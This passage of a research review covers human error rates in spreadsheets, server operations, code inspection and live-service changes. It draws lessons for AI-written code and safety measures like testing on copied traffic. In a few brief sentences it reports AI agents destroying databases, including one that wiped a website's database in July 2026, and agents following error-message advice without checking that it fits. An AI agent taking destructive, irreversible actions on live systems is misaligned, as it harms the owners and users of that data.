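| Add a column beside a group of columns | An average ignores the new column | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Sort a table containing named cells | The names now refer to other people's scores | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Add entries at the top and bottom of a list | Totals and averages omit them | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Sort a table of students | The average for one class includes students from others | 5 of 9 (56%) |
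| Add rows for a new class | The overall average omits them | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Move the first or last row of a group | The group's average takes in unrelated rows | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Copy a formula down a column | The copies refer to the wrong cells | 0 of 11 |

The totals vary because the researchers left out people who had not finished a task or whose other mistakes kept them from reaching the risky step. Some people noticed a problem but fixed only part of it. Four of those who added entries at both ends of the list corrected the formula at only one end. Nobody who ran into the problem with named cells fixed it.

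Coblenz and colleagues call most of these rates "orders of magnitude" higher than Panko's 3.9%, but the figures measure different things. Panko's is the share of all cells that contain an error, including the easy ones. The new figures are the share of people who fail at one operation, which the researchers chose because it is easy to get wrong. They acknowledge that they designed the tasks to produce these situations and do not know how often such situations arise in ordinary work. If one edit in a hundred were of this kind, a failure rate of 60% would add 0.6 errors per 100 edits.

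The study is better evidence of where faults come from. The original formulas were correct and the edits were what the task asked for, so someone checking only the edited cells would have seen nothing wrong. Another 13 people did the same tasks in Kale, an experimental spreadsheet program in which formulas follow their data when rows move. Four of the six errors that had occurred in Google Sheets did not occur at all. Adding a column still led to an error for 11 of the 13, because Kale could not determine that the new column belonged in the average.

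### Operators on a running auction service

The closest precedent for an agent with access to a live system is an experiment at Rutgers University. Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, built an auction site modelled on eBay. Two web servers received requests and passed them to five application servers, which shared one database. A program simulated customers by sending 200 requests per second, about 35% of what the site could handle.

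The 21 volunteers were 14 graduate students, two members of the department's computing staff and five professional programmers. The researchers classed 11 of them as novices, five as intermediate and five as experts. Before each task, the researchers explained how the site worked and gave the volunteers a diagram and written instructions. The volunteers could also watch a live measurement of how many requests the site handled per second.

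There were six kinds of task. Three were planned maintenance, and in the other three the researchers broke something and asked the operator to find and repair it:

| Task | Average time | Novice runs | Intermediate runs | Expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 1 hour | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Upgrade a web server | 2 hours | 0 | 2 | 3 |
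| Repair a crashed, misconfigured web server | 1 hour 20 minutes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Repair frozen application servers | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Find a failing disk | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In these 43 runs, the operators made 42 mistakes, 19 of which reduced throughput. This rate of about one mistake per run is not directly comparable to 3.9 per 100 cells, because each run involved an hour or more of work and many separate commands. The paper does not give the number of commands, so the figure cannot be converted into a rate per action.

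Twenty-four of the mistakes were in configuration. To add an application server, for instance, operators had to list it in a file on each web server. Two operators left two servers with the same name in that file, which crashed the program that forwarded requests. Throughput fell by about 50% when the mistake affected one web server and about 90% when it affected both. These operators had still not found the cause after an average of 20 minutes, and the researchers had to show them.

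Another 14 mistakes involved restarting software incorrectly. Each web server had two copies of the web server program, and several operators changed the settings of one and then started the other. Five people shut down both web servers at once while adding the application server, taking the site offline when they could have left one running.

When something was already broken, operators often made it worse by misjudging the cause. Some followed the advice in error messages without considering whether it fitted the problem. They raised a web server's connection limit, for example, because a message suggested that the server was busy and needed a higher one. In the disk task, three of the four experts never found the fault, and two of those three saw but ignored messages that the disk was malfunctioning.

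Some mistakes had no visible effect during the run. Three novices started the new application server correctly but left its name off the last line of the configuration file, so it never received any requests. The site had capacity to spare, so nothing slowed down. One operator accidentally made the database's files read-only. The database kept working because it had already opened them, but it could not have saved anything after its next restart. Three others set up the new version of the web server to use files from the old version's folder, which would work until somebody deleted the old version.

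Of the 40 mistakes that the researchers could later reproduce, 29 (73%) took effect immediately and 11 were latent. By comparison, 60% of the confirmed spreadsheet errors in the Dartmouth study changed a result. Neither figure measures how many of the faults would have done lasting damage.

The experts made mistakes in a large share of their runs. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the experts having done most of the hardest tasks, and half of the 14 expert runs were on the web server upgrade and the failing disk, two tasks no novice attempted. But difficulty may not fully explain the mistakes. People at all three levels added an application server, and the descriptions of their mistakes show about one per run at each level: eight for the eight novices, five for the four intermediates and two for the two experts. Two experts are too few for a proper comparison, but their results give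 no sign that experience reduced mistakes.

### Checking a change on copied traffic

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a system to test an operator's changes on realistic traffic before customers could see the effects. It works in five steps:

1. The operator moves a server out of the live service into a separate zone of the same network. A barrier blocks ordinary traffic between the zone and the live servers.
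2. The operator changes the server as usual.
3. The system surrounds the server with simple stand-ins for the rest of the site and sends it copies of real requests, either recorded earlier or duplicated as they arrive.
4. It compares the server's responses with those that an unchanged server gave to the same requests.
5. If they match, the operator restarts the server in the live service without altering its configuration again.

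The researchers tested the system by replaying the 40 mistakes they could reproduce. It caught 26 of them, including 22 of the 29 with immediate effects and four of the 11 latent ones. They assumed it would also have caught the two they could not reproduce, because those resembled ones it had caught, which gives their headline figure of 28 out of 42. In the four latent mistakes it caught, the web servers' list did not include the new application server correctly. Testing one server at a time missed these four, which showed up only when the researchers tested each web server together with the new machine.

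The researchers designed the system after studying these mistakes, so its high score on them is not surprising. In a fairer test, a small trial with new operators, seven graduate students completed eight runs and made nine mistakes. The system caught six, again two-thirds. In one run, it stopped an operator from putting an unconfigured web server into service but could not show the operator what was wrong. The operator tried to fix the problem for 35 minutes, then gave up.

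The usual alternative is offline testing, in which operators try out changes on a separate copy of the site. The researchers estimated that this would have caught 17 of the 42 mistakes, or 40%. They reasoned through each mistake without running a test, and assumed that operators would not repeat simple mistakes on the live site. Offline testing did worse mainly because operators have to change the live configuration afterwards and can make new mistakes when they do. For example, an operator could list a new server correctly in the test copy but forget to list it on the real site.

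Undo, which Brown and Patterson had proposed for an email service, lets operators return a system to an earlier state. Used alone, it would not have prevented any of the mistakes from reaching the live site, and all except the latent ones and the security weaknesses would have affected customers immediately. Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and nobody had noticed the new server that received no requests. Undo shortens a failure after it has begun, so it can usefully be combined with either kind of testing.

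Checking on copied traffic used an extra 24% to 39% of a web server's processor capacity when the system copied every request and response. Copying less reduced this to between 13% and 22%. The system did not catch unnecessary restarts or hardware replacements, because the server works normally afterwards.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison works only when the changed server should give the same answers as before, as with an upgrade or an extra machine. When a change is meant to alter the site's behaviour, there is no correct server to compare it with, and the system can check only for general problems such as missing content. Databases are also difficult to check, because copying a large one may require taking it out of service first.

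### What carries over to machine authors

The kinds of mistakes people made in these experiments are a better guide to what might happen when AI writes the code than the error rates are.

An AI system does not get tired or click on the wrong cell, so it should avoid most mechanical errors. But these made up only 23% of all errors in one of Panko's two experiments and 3% in the other. An AI system that made no mechanical errors, but made every other kind at the human rate, would still make between 3.0 and 3.8 errors per 100 cells, instead of 3.9.

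Omissions are harder to predict. The students who forgot the crew's size had been told it, and a model that can reread the whole request may be less likely to miss such a detail. Rereading does not help with facts that the request leaves out, such as which of two installed copies of a program is in use, or which formulas elsewhere depend on a row. A person or a model has to find those facts in the system itself, and the operators often failed to do so even with a diagram and written instructions.

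Like the operators, agents may also tend to do whatever an error message suggests. Madden's account of databases lost to agents describes the same behaviour.

The results for groups may not carry over to several AI systems working together. A group of people catches more omissions because different members notice different things. Several copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so three of them may not make 78% fewer errors than one.

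Overconfidence remains a problem because a person still decides whether to run the code. Panko cites an experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people judged the accuracy of short and long spreadsheets, some neatly formatted and some not. They trusted the long, neat ones most, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. AI systems can produce long, neatly formatted code in seconds, so length and neatness are poor reasons to trust it.

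Of the methods in these experiments, testing a change on copied traffic depends least on who made the change, because the test measures how the server behaves. The barrier around the test zone could be just as valuable. Such a barrier would have kept the agent that wiped the website's database in July 2026 from reaching that database, and the agent's command would probably have failed with a connection error.

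## Experiments in finding errors

A fault does no damage if someone finds it before the code takes effect. To measure how often people do, researchers usually plant a known number of errors in a spreadsheet or program, give it to readers who have not seen it before, and count the errors each reader reports. The share of faults found is called the *detection rate*. Good experiments also count false alarms, because a reader could reach a detection rate of 100% by marking every cell as wrong.

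### One reader or three

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Each student first inspected it alone, and Panko tried to keep them from hurrying. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three.

Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors on average. The groups reported 83%, with the largest gains on the errors that were hardest to find. None of the 20 groups found a new error during its meeting. The members only pooled what they had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

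Three readers should have done better than that. If each misses 37% of the errors, and one reader's misses have nothing to do with another's, all three will miss the same error only about 5% of the time:

P(at least one of three finds it) = 1 − (1 − 0.63)^3 = 95%

The groups of three readers missed 17% of the errors, more than three times as many as three independent readers would have missed. The one error lost in a meeting barely affects this result, because the 20 groups had 160 errors to find in total. The groups found 83%, slightly less than the 86% that two independent readers would have found.

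The likely reason is that some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and a reader has a 95% chance of finding each easy one and a 31% chance of finding each hard one. One reader would then find 63% of the errors on average. Three readers would find nearly all the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, or 84% overall, which is almost what Panko's groups achieved.

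A second experiment had a similar result. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 34 accounting and finance students to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. On average, each student corrected 58%. The researchers then counted the errors corrected by at least one student in every possible group of three. The average was 81%, but it would have been 93% if the students' misses had been independent. The groups never met, so a badly run meeting cannot explain the gap.

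### Which errors readers miss

In 2004, Warren Anderson asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience to look for 15 planted errors. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet and gave each a score for every error, with partial credit for a near miss. Aurigemma and Panko reprint the results in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, including these:

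| Planted error | People who found it | Average score of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Wrong order of operations | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula adds up values that it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
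| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

On average, people found 37% of the 15 errors. Fewer than 40% of people found seven of them, and nobody found all 15. Panko's 2016 review counts 14 errors and describes seven as half.

If all 15 errors had been equally hard to find, three independent readers would together have found 74% of them. The figure drops to 66% when calculated from each error's own detection rate. Ten readers would together have an 18% chance of finding the date problem.

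Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, because researchers tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and few plant omissions or misunderstandings of the business. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own while projecting a company's income. Other students, inspecting one spreadsheet each, found 54 of the errors, or 56%. That is close to the 60% average Panko gives for nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, so planting errors does not seem to distort the results much for human readers.

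About 84% of the natural errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind. Such an error can leave a formula that looks sensible. Inspectors found 48% of the planning errors, compared with 69% of the errors in which the student had the right calculation in mind but entered it wrongly.

Proofreaders have a similar difficulty. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), also by Panko, reports that they catch 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word.

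Panko warns in a 2016 review that readers seldom find omissions, especially when the author misunderstood the situation. People did find Anderson's missing variable more often than any other error, but that omission left a gap in a formula they could see. If the author leaves out a whole requirement, the reader must compare the work with the original request to notice. AI reviewers can also need knowledge from outside the file. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), their detection rate for planted bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on whether they could infer the error from the code.

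In Panko's wall experiment, only three of 19 students corrected their own faulty spreadsheets. People may be poor at checking their own work because someone who misread the request will probably check the result against the same misreading. The figure counts whole spreadsheets rather than individual errors, so it is not a detection rate, but it gives little reason to accept an author's own check in place of a second reader's.

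Readers also find more of the errors they are told to look for. Howe and Simkin told 228 students that a spreadsheet might contain spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid later adapted that spreadsheet for their own experiment but did not give the hint. Their students corrected 11% of the clerical errors, and most of the professionals who took part thought such errors irrelevant.

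People who find an error may still fix it incorrectly. In Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet, one formula referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the 13 professionals, 38% corrected it, while another 46% noticed the problem but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

### Experience and layout

Experiments have given mixed results on whether experienced people find more errors. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes a 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and others in which certified accountants found slightly more errors than other people. Experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than inexperienced ones but found almost exactly the same share of errors.

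Bishop and McDaid's professionals, by contrast, corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, while the students corrected 58% in an average of 36 minutes. The researchers point out that Galletta's participants rated their own expertise, which may have blurred the difference. But there were only 13 professionals, and they worked on an emailed file with no time limit, while the students had a single class period.

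The professionals did worse than the students on one formula, which used a limit of 7,000 where the instructions on the sheet called for 70,000. Only 38% of them corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and nobody who missed the error the first time corrected it the second time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they did not read it closely.

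Spreadsheet layout affected error detection less than one might expect. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) gave 113 business students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors, in one of five formats. The students found about half of the errors overall. Those with a printout found more than those at a screen but took longer, which may explain the gain. A printout with each formula beneath its result did not help students find errors, though it seemed to reduce false alarms.

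Surprisingly, students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers. Perhaps many of them judged the figures by whether they looked reasonable and made little use of the formulas. If so, showing someone the code before it runs may achieve less than it appears to.

### A randomised trial at Lucent

Software companies have inspected code in a more organised way since 1976, when Michael Fagan published the method most still follow. The programmer who wrote the code first explains it to a small team. The members read it separately, usually for up to two hours, then meet to agree on which problems are real. Someone records the results, but the team does not try to fix anything at the meeting.

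*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested variations of this method on a real project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone-switching system. Over 18 months, a pool of 11 experienced developers carried out 88 inspections of pieces of code averaging about 300 lines. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four reviewers would read it and whether a second team would also read it. With two teams, they also varied whether the author had to fix the errors the first team found before the second team began.

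Two reviewers found more defects per line than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference. Having the author repair the code between the two teams' reviews brought no reliable gain, and with two reviewers in each team, it doubled the typical wait before the final meeting from 10 working days to 20.

The evidence for a second reviewer comes from few inspections. The researchers had promised the developers that they would drop any arrangement that seemed to endanger the project, and they dropped single reviewers after only seven inspections. Stopping because early results look bad can exaggerate a difference. The trial is still stronger evidence than most, because the researchers assigned reviewers at random and the work was real.

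Teams of four reviewers did no better than teams of two, which is odd because reviewers found as many defects each in the larger teams and their lists rarely overlapped. The larger teams should have found about twice as many. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams' meetings threw out some real defects, since they rejected a greater share of the issues that reviewers raised. Among reports from other companies, one found no difference between teams of three, four and five, while another, cited by Panko, found that a fourth member made a notable difference.

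The lack of overlap between reviewers' findings does not mean they never missed the same defects. Inspectors at Lucent typically found 12 defects per 1,000 lines, or three or four in a piece of code of average length, so there were few defects that two reviewers could both find. Defects that everyone missed would not appear in the data.

The meetings at Lucent were also more productive than Panko's. About 30% of the defects first came up there, compared with none in the student groups and about 5% in an earlier industrial study. The author attended the Lucent meetings. In them, one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud a few lines at a time, which may have given people a useful second reading.

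Only 13% of the issues the reviewers wrote down before the meetings turned out to be defects, meaning mistakes that affected how the program worked. About half required no change, and most of the others concerned style. Inspection took about 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, including the meetings. Dividing that by 12 defects gives roughly two person-hours per defect.

### Why published detection rates differ

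Published estimates of the share of errors one person finds when reading code range from about 20% to above 60%. Panko has put it at about 40% in his 2006 paper, 40% to 60% in *Thinking is Bad*, and 20% to 40% in his 2016 review. Aurigemma and Panko (2014) write in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* that code experiments have produced rates similar to the 63% they report for spreadsheets.

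Some of this variation comes from the summaries. The 2006 and 2016 papers both rely on experiments by Myers and by Johnson and Tjahjono. The 2016 paper adds others, including the Lucent trial, which could not measure a detection rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but gave up because reviewers often found completely different defects.

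The choice of faults probably matters more. In Anderson's study, detection rates for different faults in a single spreadsheet ranged from 2% to 58%, so a researcher could get almost any average in that range by planting a different mix. Time and instructions also affect the result. One careful reader would probably find about half the faults in a piece of code, and fewer when the faults depend on facts the reader does not have.

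Team inspection finds a larger share of faults. Panko estimates that one round finds 60% to 80% of them in some papers and 70% to 80% in another. That is still not enough to make an ordinary draft reliable, because reducing 2 faults per 100 lines to 0.2 means removing 90% of them. Companies therefore combine several rounds of inspection with testing, and typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on the two together.

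### Reading speed and the size of a change

Panko's 2006 paper includes a result that he left out of the 1999 one. The 60 students had to inspect the spreadsheet for 45 minutes, but Panko let another group stop whenever they felt they had done all they could. That group took 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors, compared with 63% for the 60 students. Panko does not say whether he assigned students to the two groups at random, but the result suggests that people stop reading while there are still errors they could find.

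Bishop and McDaid's software recorded every cell that a person selected and for how long. The share of cells that a person selected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. People can't correct errors in cells they skip, but the figure does not prove that looking at more cells would have helped everyone, because more capable people may look at more cells.

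Aurigemma and Panko give code inspection guidelines of at most 100 to 200 lines an hour and about 100 statements a session, and say that detection rates fall rapidly above that speed. Lucent's developers generally kept to 300 lines in at most two hours. At 150 lines an hour, one person would need almost seven hours to read a 1,000-line change, or four sessions of no more than two hours each.

Company records provide most of the support for these limits. They show that inspectors who read faster report fewer defects per line, but this could be partly because people read simple code quickly and simple code has fewer defects. This problem affects Panko's student groups less because everyone had the same spreadsheet, but his results don't cover large changes. Panko says researchers still need to establish the right size for a spreadsheet inspection.

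Carefully inspecting a whole working file takes a lot of time. Panko's own commercial inspections took about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 person-hours in all. An owner who would commit that much time to a major financial model is unlikely to do so for a script that an AI system wrote in a minute.

### Automatic checking

Static analysis programs search code for suspicious patterns without running it. In a spreadsheet, they might flag a number stored as text or a formula that differs from its neighbours. They are much faster than human readers, so some consultants have proposed using them instead of inspection.

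Early tests were encouraging. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real corporate spreadsheet and tried several programs on it. SpACE scored highest at 84%, Spreadsheet Detective scored 80% and Operis Analysis Kit scored 65%. Excel Auditor scored 27%, but the researchers had used only its automatic features. Nixon both planted the errors and judged whether each program had passed, nearly passed or failed, so the marking could easily have been generous.

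Anderson's 11 programs averaged only 27%, but they did very well on numbers stored as text, which most people missed. They did very badly on errors in the order of operations, which most people caught. A program and a reader could therefore complement each other, at least on these errors.

The programs were almost useless on natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run Excel's built-in error check and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, on the 44 spreadsheets with 97 errors. The students already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether a warning would have helped an inspector, with doubtful cases decided in the programs' favor. Out of 970 chances (97 errors, five students and two programs), they recorded five useful warnings, or 0.5%.

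That percentage is somewhat misleading, although counting differently leads to the same conclusion. A program should produce the same warnings for every student, so the five students were mostly judging the same output. One student recorded all five useful warnings, and the other four evidently disagreed. *Auditing spreadsheets* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) counts errors instead of chances, which gives the program five out of 97, or 5%, compared with 56% for human inspectors.

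The result seems to conflict with the Dartmouth audit, in which programs led auditors to about four-fifths of the mistakes they found. But the auditors found more than half of those using maps of the formulas, which Aurigemma and Panko did not test. The Dartmouth files were also much larger, with long runs of copied formulas in which an inconsistent cell stands out. Any planning errors the auditors missed would lower the programs' true detection rate.

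A program can also give false reassurance. Schalkwijk and colleagues showed eight auditors a presentation of a tool that marks risky parts of a spreadsheet in colour. The second author had founded the company developing the tool. Five auditors said it would help direct an audit, but only three were positive about its risk warnings. One said that when a sheet is green, "then it will be correct". Given the evidence from natural errors, trusting a green sheet in this way would be dangerous.

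### Guided testing for people who are not programmers

Unlike a reader, a tester runs the calculation and checks the answer. Professionals learn to choose inputs that exercise every part of a program. Researchers at Oregon State University and their colleagues tried to build that knowledge into a spreadsheet, using a method they called "what you see is what you test".

*End-User Software Engineering* explains it with a teacher's spreadsheet of grades:

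1. When the teacher sees a value that is correct, she ticks it.
2. The program works out which references between cells produced that value and counts them as tested. If a formula has two branches, only the one that ran counts.
3. The borders of the cells change from red through purple to blue as more of their references pass a test.
4. If the teacher changes a formula, the cells that depend on it lose their tested status.
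5. If she marks a value as wrong instead, the program shades the cells that contributed to it, with the darkest shade on the most suspicious.

A "Help Me Test" button searches for inputs that would exercise an untested reference. *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, by Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, reports that the button found such inputs in under four seconds about 90% of the time.

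The teacher can also enter assertions, which are limits on what a cell may contain. If the teacher limits every grade to between 0 and 100, the program works out the range each later formula could produce. If the weights in an average add up to 105%, the result could range from 0 to 105, and the program circles the conflict with the teacher's limit in red. The teacher learns of the fault even if no student's grade is wrong yet.

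*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier experiments in which the coloured borders helped people test more thoroughly and efficiently and find faults. Burnett, Cook, Pendse and others ran a controlled experiment on assertions with 59 end users. Everyone had the coloured borders, and those who also had assertions were significantly better at fixing bugs.

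The second group in that experiment had a considerable advantage. According to the list of results on Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* project page, computer scientists had put the assertions in beforehand, so the participants received expert knowledge of what the values should be. Wilson and colleagues later showed that people would enter assertions of their own. To draw attention to the feature, the program displayed deliberately poor guesses, such as that an employee's hours on Monday should be between −1 and 0. Most people who noticed these guesses eventually replaced them with sensible limits.

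The researchers who invented the method also ran the experiments, using a research spreadsheet, Forms/3, instead of a commercial one. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling a Dataflow Testing Methodology to the Multiparadigm World of Commercial Spreadsheets* that the many copied formulas in ordinary spreadsheets severely limit the method's efficiency. A blue border also does not guarantee that a formula is correct, since a person who ticks a wrong value will mark a faulty formula as tested.

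Someone who has asked an AI system for a script can test it without understanding the code, provided they know the right answer. They also need somewhere safe to run the test, as in the trial on copied traffic at Rutgers, because trying a command that deletes records on the only copy could destroy them. Assertions are easier to apply in this situation. For example, a rule could block any command that would delete more than a set number of records, although these experiments did not test such rules.

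The table gives the measured results for each kind of check. The rates are shares of the faults present, except where it says otherwise.

| Practice | Measured detection rate | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author rereads own spreadsheet | 3 of 19 people corrected theirs | One rereading | Weak: one small group of students |
| One person inspects a spreadsheet | About 60% on average, from 2% to 58% by type of error in one experiment | About 30 to 45 minutes for a small spreadsheet | Good for small spreadsheets: nine experiments, many with students |
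| Three people inspect a spreadsheet and pool their finds | 81% to 83% | Three times the reading, plus any meeting | Fair: one experiment and one set of simulated groups |
| One person inspects code | 20% to 60% or slightly more | An hour for every 100 to 200 lines | Fair: many experiments, but the faults vary widely |
| A team inspects code | 60% to 80% per round | About 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines at Lucent | Fair: experiments and company records |
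| Two code reviewers instead of one | More defects per line, but no known rate | A second person's reading time | Fair: a randomised trial with few single-reviewer inspections |
| Program flags suspicious cells, planted errors | 27% to 84% | Little reading, but people must sort the warnings | Weak: testers knew where the errors were |
| Program flags suspicious cells, natural errors | 0.5% to 5% | The same | Fair: one study of 97 errors by students |
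| Guided testing with assertions | Significantly more bugs fixed, but no comparable rate | Someone must know the right values and limits | Fair: controlled experiments by the method's inventors |

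## Records of failed changes to live systems made by people

When an online service fails, the company that runs it usually writes a report on what happened and why. Most of these reports leave out the changes that worked, so it is hard to calculate a failure rate from them.

### Three internet services

In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied failure reports from three large services, which they gave false names. Online was an internet portal, Content stored and distributed files, and ReadMostly was a long-established service whose users mainly read data. The researchers separated component failures, such as a broken disk, from service failures, which users could notice. They counted the operators as a component and attributed each service failure to the first component that failed.

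| Service | Period | Component failures | Service failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 7 months | 296 | 40 |
| Content | 3 months | 205 | 56 |
| ReadMostly | 6 months | Not supplied | 21 |

Operator error was the largest single cause of service failures at Online and Content. The researchers call the shares of failures by cause "strikingly similar" to those Jim Gray found in Tandem computers in 1986, when operators caused 42% of failures and software 25%. Network problems caused 76% of service failures at ReadMostly, which had simpler and better-tested software, more spare machines and fewer day-to-day changes.

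In all three services, more than half of the operator errors that led to service failures were configuration errors, and in one service nearly all were. Most happened during routine changes, such as adding hardware or installing new software, rather than while someone was fixing another problem.

Hardware and software faults caused more of the component failures than operators did, but a spare machine could usually take over. An operator often edits a file that every machine uses, so the spare machines get the same mistake. The same is true of any script that changes a shared file, whoever wrote it. Operator errors also often took much longer to repair.

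In several of the cases, people acted reasonably but did not know the state of the system. One operator switched off a program on an email server without realising that the server needed it to check who had sent each message. The server then silently discarded messages that users had posted to newsgroups.

In another case, one of the services lost the database in which it recorded its own problems. The database's tape backup had been broken for a year and a half, which seemed unimportant because a second machine held a copy. One night the disk with the original failed, and later that evening, before anyone had noticed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues class this as an understandable operator error. Nobody could have seen the problem by reading the operator's command, because it was correct for a machine that held only a spare copy.

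### Which precautions would have helped

The researchers then asked which precautions could have prevented or reduced 40 of Online's service failures. Testing the live system would have helped in 26 of them (65%). These tests would imitate a user, for example by posting a message to a newsgroup and checking that it appears. Better monitoring would have shortened more than 10 failures, and more spare equipment would have helped with nine. Automatic checks of configuration files also looked promising.

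The researchers judged these figures with hindsight and did not measure any reduction in failures. They tried to be fair by assuming only tests that a sensible team might have run. Online already used several of the precautions to some extent, so a service with none might gain more. Tests that imitate users are hard to write and need updating whenever the service changes, so the researchers considered monitoring and spare equipment more worthwhile.

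In one failure, Online upgraded the program that looked up email addresses, and the new version sent incorrectly formatted queries to a database. The program had passed its tests because the fault appeared only when it ran with the existing database. When the lookups failed, the program kept retrying until it overloaded the database and brought down every service that used the database. Operators ended the failure by returning to the old version and restarting the machines.

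The study also gives reason for caution about company records in general. Oppenheimer and colleagues had expected to get their figures from simple database queries. But operators often filled in the forms wrongly, including the cause and whether customers had noticed, so the researchers read the written account of every problem instead.

### Configuration errors and cloud outages

In 2011, Yin and colleagues published a study of 546 configuration errors, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source programs. Depending on the program, 70% to 85.5% of the errors were wrong values for individual settings. Of those, 38% to 54% broke a clear rule about what the setting could contain, so an automatic checker could have caught them. The others were values the software accepted but that were wrong for the situation.

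Between 22% and 57% of the configuration errors involved settings outside the program being studied, some of them on a different machine. A reviewer who read only the program's own configuration file would have missed these errors. The study drew its errors from reported problems, so it does not measure how many configuration changes go wrong.

Established services do not seem to outgrow such failures. *Paper Review* (2016) summarises Gunawi and colleagues' study of 597 cloud outages. The study found relatively few outages from young services, although the reviewer had expected them to have more than mature ones. The reviewer's explanation is that mature services keep adding features and users, so old kinds of problem return in new forms. But the study compared numbers of outages, not rates, so there may just have been fewer young services to fail.

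### How many outages follow a change

According to Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's method of running services, roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. The chapter offers no data for this figure. The closest published evidence is Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the reports that its engineers wrote after outages between 2010 and 2017:

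| What triggered the outage | Share |
|---|---|
| Release of a new version of a program | 37% |
| Release of a new configuration | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The top two rows add up to 68%, which fits the claim. But the table lists only the eight most common triggers, and their shares add up to 100%. Google may have left out rarer triggers before calculating the percentages, in which case changes caused a slightly smaller share of all outages. The *Introduction* elsewhere counts a new type of user traffic as a change, and including users' behaviour would raise the figure to 77%.

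A trigger is also different from an underlying cause. For example, a new configuration can trigger an outage by activating a dormant fault in the software. Google classifies causes separately from triggers, and attributes 41% of outages to software and 20% to failures in the development process.

The share of damage caused by changes can look much smaller when it is measured differently. *Incidents*, an analysis of outages at another company, found that changes were the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the harm to customers. That analysis weighted each incident by its effect on customers, whereas Google's table shows the share of outages, and this difference alone could explain the gap.

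The 70% figure is the share of outages caused by changes, so it doesn't show how likely a change is to fail. Suppose two services each have ten outages a year, seven of them caused by changes. If one service has 50 changes a year and the other has 10,000, then 14% of the first service's changes cause an outage, compared with 0.07% of the second's.

### The change failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires counting successful changes as well as failed ones. The best-known attempt to do this is an annual survey by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the *change failure rate* as the share of releases to a live system that need immediate intervention, such as returning to the old version or issuing a quick fix.

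DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It asked approximately what percentage of their changes or releases made the service worse and then needed a remedy:

| Change failure rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | 8.5% |
| 2% to 4% | 8.1% |
| 4% to 8% | 19.6% |
| 8% to 16% | 26.0% |
| 16% to 32% | 19.5% |
| 32% to 64% | 12.5% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% |

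The median respondent is in the 8% to 16% band, probably at around 12%. The average must be between 14% and 26%, depending on where respondents fall within their bands, and is higher than the median because a few reported very high rates.

Even 12% would be a poor base rate for a single change. The answers are estimates, and DORA tells teams that precision is not always necessary. People can also answer for either changes or releases, and a release may contain many changes. If each monthly release contains 50 independent changes, a team would see 20% of its releases fail with only about 0.45% of the changes faulty.

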